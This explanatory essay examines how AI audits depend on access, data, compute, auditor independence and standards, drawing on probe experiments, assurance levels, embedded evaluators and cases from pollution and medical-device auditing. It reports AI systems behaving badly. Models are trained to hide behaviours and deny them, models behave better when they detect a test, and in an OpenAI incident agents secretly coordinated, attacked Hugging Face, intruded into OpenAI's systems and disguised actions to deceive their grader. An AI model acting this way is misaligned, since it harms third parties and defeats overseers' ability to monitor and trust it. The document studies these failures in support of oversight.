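Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how access, data and computing power affect audits on three tasks. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers and then used to judge new ones. They varied the probe's depth of access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

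For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. They used the probe to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a tool that answers yes or no, this is the difference in selection rates. They measured the probe's accuracy by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

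Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Deeper access probably helped less because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. A real auditor would probably count the selections, which can be done without access to the model's internals.

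The second task was to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes responded to a probe about one input with the model's answer to a similar input that got the opposite result. For example, if an auditor asked about an applicant that a vendor's hiring tool rejects, the vendor could return the tool's decision for a similar applicant it accepts.

The measure here was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more likely to be swapped than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer (a stage in the model's calculation) nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input another 0.05. The resulting average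 of about 0.69 is better than guessing but far from reliable.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues tested how well a probe could tell lies from honest replies in four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probe on cases in which a model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers.

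With full access and the most data, the probe averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On one new kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often slightly worsened performance on new kinds, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the first kind. An auditor who reports that a lie detector is 99 per cent accurate therefore needs to specify the kinds of lie it was tested on.

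Simulated audits of small classifiers are useful for showing what information a task depends on. A bare "yes" doesn't reveal which applicant it refers to, whatever the model's size, so the result for swapped answers should hold for real hiring tools too. The exact figures probably won't hold, because the small classifiers had only five inputs and the researchers knew everyone's group, which auditors of real hiring tools often don't. The probe in the second task trained on about 1,050 models with labelled examples of cheating, which no auditor of hiring tools is likely to have. The figures for the fairness task come from the best of the 64 runs, so a typical auditor would do worse.

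Casper and colleagues are therefore right that an auditor needs to see more than a model's outputs when the auditor suspects the vendor of cheating or is looking for rare and hidden failures. They are not right about audits that compare selection rates, where the auditor should ask for more data before asking for the model's internals.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Even for hidden failures, deeper access helps only if the auditor can interpret what it reveals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent guessed correctly at least once in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best black-box tool, which used another model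 to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

Tools that examined or altered the models' internals helped with some models and did little for others, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model and often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so a more capable investigator might gain more from the same access.

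*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes similar tests on models with planted clinical biases. All three white-box tools helped uncover racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. Auditors who relied on outputs did best when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so a bias that never appears there may be the hardest for them to catch.

Training data can be especially valuable to an auditor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which several teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. That team also lacked the model's weights, as Goyal and colleagues note, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

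### When a system behaves differently under test

Black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the system responds to the auditor as it would to any other user. Cen and Alur argue that the results are guaranteed to reflect this behaviour, but a company that recognises an auditor's queries could give them special treatment, and a language model may detect a test and behave better than usual.

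Suppose 20 out of 100 systems have a serious fault, and a test catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones with no false alarms. Of the 82 systems that pass, two are faulty, or about 2 per cent. Now suppose half of the faulty systems behave well during tests. The test catches only nine, and 11 of the 91 systems that pass are faulty, or 12 per cent. The auditor's reports would look the same in both cases. A failed test would still be strong evidence of a fault, so the possibility that systems behave differently during tests mainly weakens the evidence from a pass.

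A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping their tests secret, making them resemble ordinary use and comparing the results with logs of real customer activity. Charnock and colleagues also recommend giving auditors access to full transcripts of a developer's internal tests, which can show whether a model behaved well only because it detected the test.

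### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, including word probabilities; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems, practices that differ from the documents, deliberate concealment |
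| 2: moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use and staff interviews, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, secret systems, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | All models, staff and processes, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
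| 4: very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in that cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that the company's internal tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its own rules for releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can catch carelessness and some exaggeration but are unlikely to catch a company determined to deceive.

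In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. To rule out a secret model, an auditor has to account for a company's computing power closely enough to notice an unreported training run, and nobody has a mature way to do that. Level 4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has run, and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A level 3 audit also needs several teams working for years, funding from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that sees the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

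The levels are for makers of frontier models, but what the auditor took on trust matters just as much for hiring tools. BABL AI sought "reasonable assurance" about bias tests that Harver had run itself. To judge the result, a reader would need to know who extracted the applicants' records and whether BABL AI could compare them with the complete database. If a vendor left out its worst month, every remaining record could still be genuine, and an auditor who saw only those records could miss the omission.

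Auditors can make it harder for a company to leave out evidence by choosing their own random samples from the original records. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing a company's private documents with its public ones and giving employees a protected way to report missing evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

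### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

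METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. Those dates excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and made unavailable even to its own researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

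The researchers could therefore describe in detail what the agents did and wrote during the attack, but couldn't determine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

They also had to check whether the evidence was complete and genuine. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI increased the total to about 1,300. To test this larger set, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

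Some of the records were false, although METR found no sign that OpenAI had altered them. The agents had been experimenting with ways to deceive the software that graded their work, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent had disguised some of its actions as something else. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Three people couldn't read nearly all the material, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR warned that it might not have noticed if they had lied.

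METR praised OpenAI for its openness and for sharing more data when asked. The investigation was much more informative than a company's own account would have been, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep providing evidence.

### Protecting companies' secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights can be extremely valuable, and someone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Even access that excludes the weights can reveal a lot. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a language model assigns to words can expose details of its size and design. An auditor who works for several competitors may carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Training data and logs may also contain personal information.

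The simplest way to protect trade secrets during an audit is to have auditors work at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Auditors can use monitored computers in a secure room and sign a confidentiality agreement. Some AI companies have gone further and embedded outside evaluators among their staff. Casper and colleagues also propose an interface that lets auditors run white-box tests without being able to copy the model's weights. They add that employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors. These measures seem adequate for most hiring tools, whose vendors already share confidential information with accountants and lawyers.

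An auditor may also need to keep its tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions could train its model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with secure hardware, which runs programs in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't look into. The developer and the auditor first check a signed statement from the chip identifying the software running there. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and publishes the result with digital fingerprints of the model and the tests. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the audited model.

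Running a compressed version of a small language model on the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. Everyone still has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for that trust. A developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can provide a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that answer from the stated input. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but creating it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15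 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Proofs are much easier to produce for simpler models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for models that work on tables of data, as many hiring and credit tools do. A vendor of such a tool could prove, without exposing the model's internals, that every answer it gave an auditor came from the model it had committed to. That would prevent the trick in Goyal and colleagues' second task, in which an auditor who saw only predictions did no better than chance. It wouldn't reveal bias, though, because a biased model that runs exactly as committed also produces valid proofs.

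*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a method that extends the idea to training data. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request a calculation, such as the share of women among the applicants in the data, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. But the proof will still be valid if the developer removed inconvenient records before making the commitment. Detecting that requires access to the company's original records so that someone can compare them with the committed data.

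## Independence: who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Good evidence is of little use if the auditor is reluctant to report a failure. ISO and IEC treat an auditor as independent if the audited company does not control it, but a company can influence an auditor it does not control. Independence therefore depends on who selects and pays the auditor, who decides what the audit covers, and who decides what the public can read.

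An auditor may be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI influenced what METR could examine and publish about the attack on Hugging Face. In a New York bias audit, the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, but the city specifies the main calculations and requires publication.

### Leniency without fraud

A company can get a favourable audit without bribing anyone, by sounding out several auditors and hiring one who seems likely to pass its product. Suppose 30 per cent of honest auditors would pass a borderline hiring tool. If the vendor approaches five of them, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The auditor it hires gives a sincere opinion, but the public never learns what the other four thought.

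Auditors also make many small judgements, such as which months of data to use or whether a vendor has adequately explained a low ratio. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may settle each doubt in the client's favour and still be able to defend every decision. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite a suggestion by Bazerman and colleagues that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Even if no individual auditor becomes more lenient, those known for failing clients will tend to lose business to the others.

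Credit ratings provide some evidence of this, because some agencies charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that one agency of each type gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but an experiment in India has tested the effect of auditors' incentives directly.

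### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over inaccurate reports. Even so, plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

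Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
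- They had an independent technical agency repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how accurate these repeat readings showed them to be.

The repeat readings, known as back-checks, can deter cheating even if most readings go unchecked. Auditors knew that the probability of a back-check was 20 per cent. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits and back-checks are independent, the agency has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but honest readings should be above the back-check about as often as below it.

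Under the old system, the errors mostly favoured the plants. Auditors falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit in 29 per cent of cases, and many of their figures were just below it. The four changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported higher emissions, closer to the back-checks, at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

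The new system also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary), based on a survey of both groups about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

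### From factories to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI auditing has much the same conflict of interest, but some of the remedies would be harder to copy.

Back-checks would suit bias audits well because a second auditor with the same applicant records should get the same selection rates, apart from differences in method. A city could pick one in five published audits at random, obtain the original records and repeat the calculations. It would need the power to demand those records from vendors as well as employers. The State Comptroller's review of New York's audits has already shown that rechecking can be worthwhile.

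Back-checks work less well when the finding is a matter of judgement, because two honest and competent evaluators may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying them for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will conclude.

Random assignment requires enough auditors who can do the same work. There may be enough for audits that compare selection rates, but very few organisations can investigate a frontier developer.

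More truthful reports may also change nothing unless somebody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, and it penalised violators surprisingly often when it had evidence. New York's Local Law 144 requires no action when an audit finds a low impact ratio, so better audits might inform the public without making any hiring tool fairer.

### The PIP breast implants

Auditors in Gujarat risked losing pay if they were careless. A breast implant scandal raised the question of whether careless certifiers must also compensate the people their work was meant to protect.

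The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as the notified body to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In those ten years, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

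Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have noticed the industrial silicone if they had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body, and the court answered in February 2017 (*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, case C-219/15).

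The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who end up with the device, and that national law governs when those people can claim damages from a notified body that culpably fails in its duties.

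Schmitt lost her case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year because TÜV Rheinland had received no evidence that would have triggered the wider duty. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, but one in Paris found it negligent in 2021.

The 2017 ruling gave certifiers an incentive to examine very little, since a certifier that does so is unlikely to find evidence that obliges it to examine more. The EU has since partly addressed this for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

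People harmed by an AI system would probably find it even harder to hold a certifier liable. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance but does not set out when an injured person can claim against them, so that will again depend largely on national law. A patient with a faulty implant can show a physical injury, but a rejected job applicant would have to prove that a competent assessor would have found the fault and that she would probably have got the job without it. For most hiring tools in Europe, she would have no notified body to sue, because the provider carries out its own assessment.

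### Evaluators inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies have recently started to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work there with company equipment and internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

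The first results appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

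Anthropic did not stop METR from disagreeing with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR will report unwelcome findings, though the disagreement was fairly mild. Telling Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test.

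OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access.

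Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can see the report before publication and request redactions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and it will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

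Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

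These terms could make it hard to use evidence from an employee who contradicts the company. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

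Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its researchers will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like" contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may be valuable, but if the report is accurate, Goodfire is a poor example of an independent assessor.

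*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own safety rules, because readers can't use that finding to attack anyone.

The table compares some of these arrangements with the audits in New York and Gujarat.

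| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | City rules fix the calculations; the client usually supplies the data | Employer must publish a summary |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | State rules | Auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | Central pool | State rules, plus back-checks | Auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
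| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment | Employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further access | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

### Better access, greater dependence

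The main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that some dangers appear long before a product is ready to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose earlier in development. The risks also depend on how a company monitors and responds to its models, which an outsider with access only to the final product can't observe. Apollo would benefit from wider use of embedded evaluators, but the argument is sound.

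In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

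The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside it. This difference weakens a comparison made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has likened embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

METR's funding partly solves the problem of auditors depending on the companies they assess. METR is funded mostly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. An evaluator like this doesn't rely on fees, but a company could still withdraw its access, which would leave it much less able to do useful work. It may therefore hesitate to publish something that would make a company do so.

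The terms of publication have improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In its more recent work at Anthropic, METR can also disclose that the company made redactions and whether they mattered. This discourages a company from hiding evidence, because readers can find out that it did so. A law could go further and bar a company from dismissing its evaluator before the evaluator has published a final report.

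### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of companies listed on the stock market. It decides who can audit these companies, investigates bad work and imposes fines. The AI version would be a non-profit body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

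An overseer could provide the back-checks that AI auditing lacks, but inspectors need agreed standards for judging an auditor's work, and those barely exist for frontier AI. Oversight also doesn't remove the basic conflict of interest, because listed companies still choose and pay their accountants. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law did not require it. Inspectors from the accounting board found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but serious deficiencies persist after twenty years of oversight.

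Brundage and colleagues also recommend accrediting frontier AI auditors, with different levels and specialities. California's registry will be a modest step towards this. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does little to make a competent auditor report bad news. Gujarat's auditors had to have relevant degrees and pass regular recertification, and they still filed false reports until their incentives changed.

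Pooled fees deal with the conflict more directly. Companies could pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay auditors it assigns. But an assigned auditor may know little about the product or have close links to a competitor, and a flat fee rewards doing as little work as possible. Gujarat countered that incentive by combining the fee with back-checks. To deal with unsuitable auditors, a regulator could let companies reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, and would then draw another at random. This would be practical for hiring tools now. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

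They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A cooling-off period makes auditors less likely to go easy on a future employer. But it also keeps people out of the work for a while, and most people who understand frontier models have worked, or may soon want to work, for a company that builds them.

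Uninvited researchers avoid most of these conflicts because they have no client. Gender Shades tested face-analysis products from companies that did not choose or pay the researchers and could not edit the results. But researchers who test a product without permission may break its terms of use, and can lose their accounts or be sued. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith research and auditing.

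Under a safe harbour, attackers could claim to be researchers, or careless researchers could publish instructions for misuse. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established best practices. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, provides for telling developers about exploitable security flaws before publication, but treats most undesirable model behaviour as a separate category. A safe harbour can't give outsiders access to internal records, however, so uninvited tests will mostly find faults visible in a product's outputs.

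### Too few auditors, and the case for paying them anyway

Most of these remedies need more auditors than the frontier AI field has. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. METR has six people at Anthropic, plans two assessments at OpenAI, and advises the European AI Office. The Illinois audit law and the White House Accord will add to the demand for auditors. If the companies they cover all turn to the same few organisations, random assignment would hardly change who audits whom, and an overseer might hesitate to disqualify an auditor whom nobody could replace.

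Because auditors are scarce, they can refuse bad terms, but the scarcity also attracts newcomers, whose work may be worse. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, which will be difficult when few people are qualified to judge it. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

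Despite these conflicts, a paid auditor can be much better than none. Suppose 30 of 100 hiring tools have a serious fault. If every vendor approves its own tool, 30 per cent of approved tools are faulty. A lenient auditor who catches half of the faulty tools and rejects no sound ones would pass 85 tools, 15 of them faulty (18 per cent). A strict auditor who catches 90 per cent of the faulty tools, again rejecting no sound ones, would pass 73, three of them faulty (4 per cent). Paid auditors also have a reputation to protect with other clients and the public, and their audits let people from outside the company see its records.

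The Gujarat experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared ordinary audits with better ones but didn't compare either with self-assessment. It shows that a system of paid audits can produce many false reports even when its formal safeguards look sound.

A lenient audit does harm if it displaces better scrutiny. Suppose a regulator would have caught 20 of the 30 faulty tools through its own investigations, but stops investigating because every tool now has an auditor. If the lenient auditor lets 15 faulty tools through, that is five more than the regulator would have missed. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed third-party assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. That risk is greatest where a certificate gives a company a legal defence, as an early draft of California's SB 813 would have done. It is much smaller for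 European hiring tools, where a paid auditor would be an extra check.

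## Standards and scope: what "compliant" refers to

Even an independent auditor with excellent evidence can pass a poor hiring tool if the standard is weak. When a vendor advertises that it is "compliant", the claim may refer to its tool, the language model inside the tool, the company's internal procedures or one employer's use of the product. A reader therefore needs to know what the standard required and what the auditor applied it to.

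### From a broad requirement to a checkable clause

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a hiring tool does so. A technical standard can settle the question by replacing "appropriate" with a requirement they can check. For example, it might require the vendor to test the tool on at least 2,000 past applicants and show that it rejects no more than 15 per cent of the suitable ones.

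Both auditors would then reach the same answer, and the vendor would know in advance what to aim for. But the clause covers less than the law did. A tool that rejects 14 per cent of suitable applicants passes even if it rejects nearly every suitable applicant who is disabled. The same threshold would also apply to hiring surgeons and shelf stackers, although the consequences of a mistake are very different.

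Drafters can avoid these problems with looser wording, such as a duty to "consider" how errors affect different applicants. Such a duty covers more, but almost any vendor could comply with it.

### The DNA software study

Jin and colleagues studied ASB 018, a standard for American forensic laboratories that contains a lot of vague wording. A standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published it in 2020. It covers software that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say that 91 American laboratories use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

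A laboratory must run its own tests of the software before using it in real cases. The tests are mainly meant to show which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that the laboratory uses it only on those. Judges may rely on these tests. In *US v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

Jin and colleagues listed everything that ASB 018 says laboratories "shall" do and gave each ambiguous requirement its most permissive reading. On that reading, all five of the published STRmix reports they checked, dating from 2016 to 2024 and running to more than 280 pages, could count as compliant. But they also found that the reports fell short of the aims of the standard and its factsheet at every stage, from choosing what to test to documenting the results. No laboratory used the failures it observed to limit the kinds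 of sample on which it would use the software.

The wording explains much of this. Before running the software, an analyst must estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can meet this requirement by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring how often a wrong estimate produces a wrong answer. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software missed true contributors in some of those 25. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the correct number, which an analyst in a real case does not know.

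Laboratories must also "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity is how reliably the software links true contributors to a sample, and specificity is how reliably it excludes everyone else. ASB 018 defines validation as checking performance against "predetermined specifications", but does not require laboratories to write any. Maryland's laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had not said beforehand what rates would be unacceptable, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

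Another clause calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To test precision, or how much the result varies when the software analyses the same sample again, Maryland used one sample with four contributors and New York used eight with two to five. The standard also requires test samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework, but it does not require the laboratory to describe that casework, and none of the five laboratories did.

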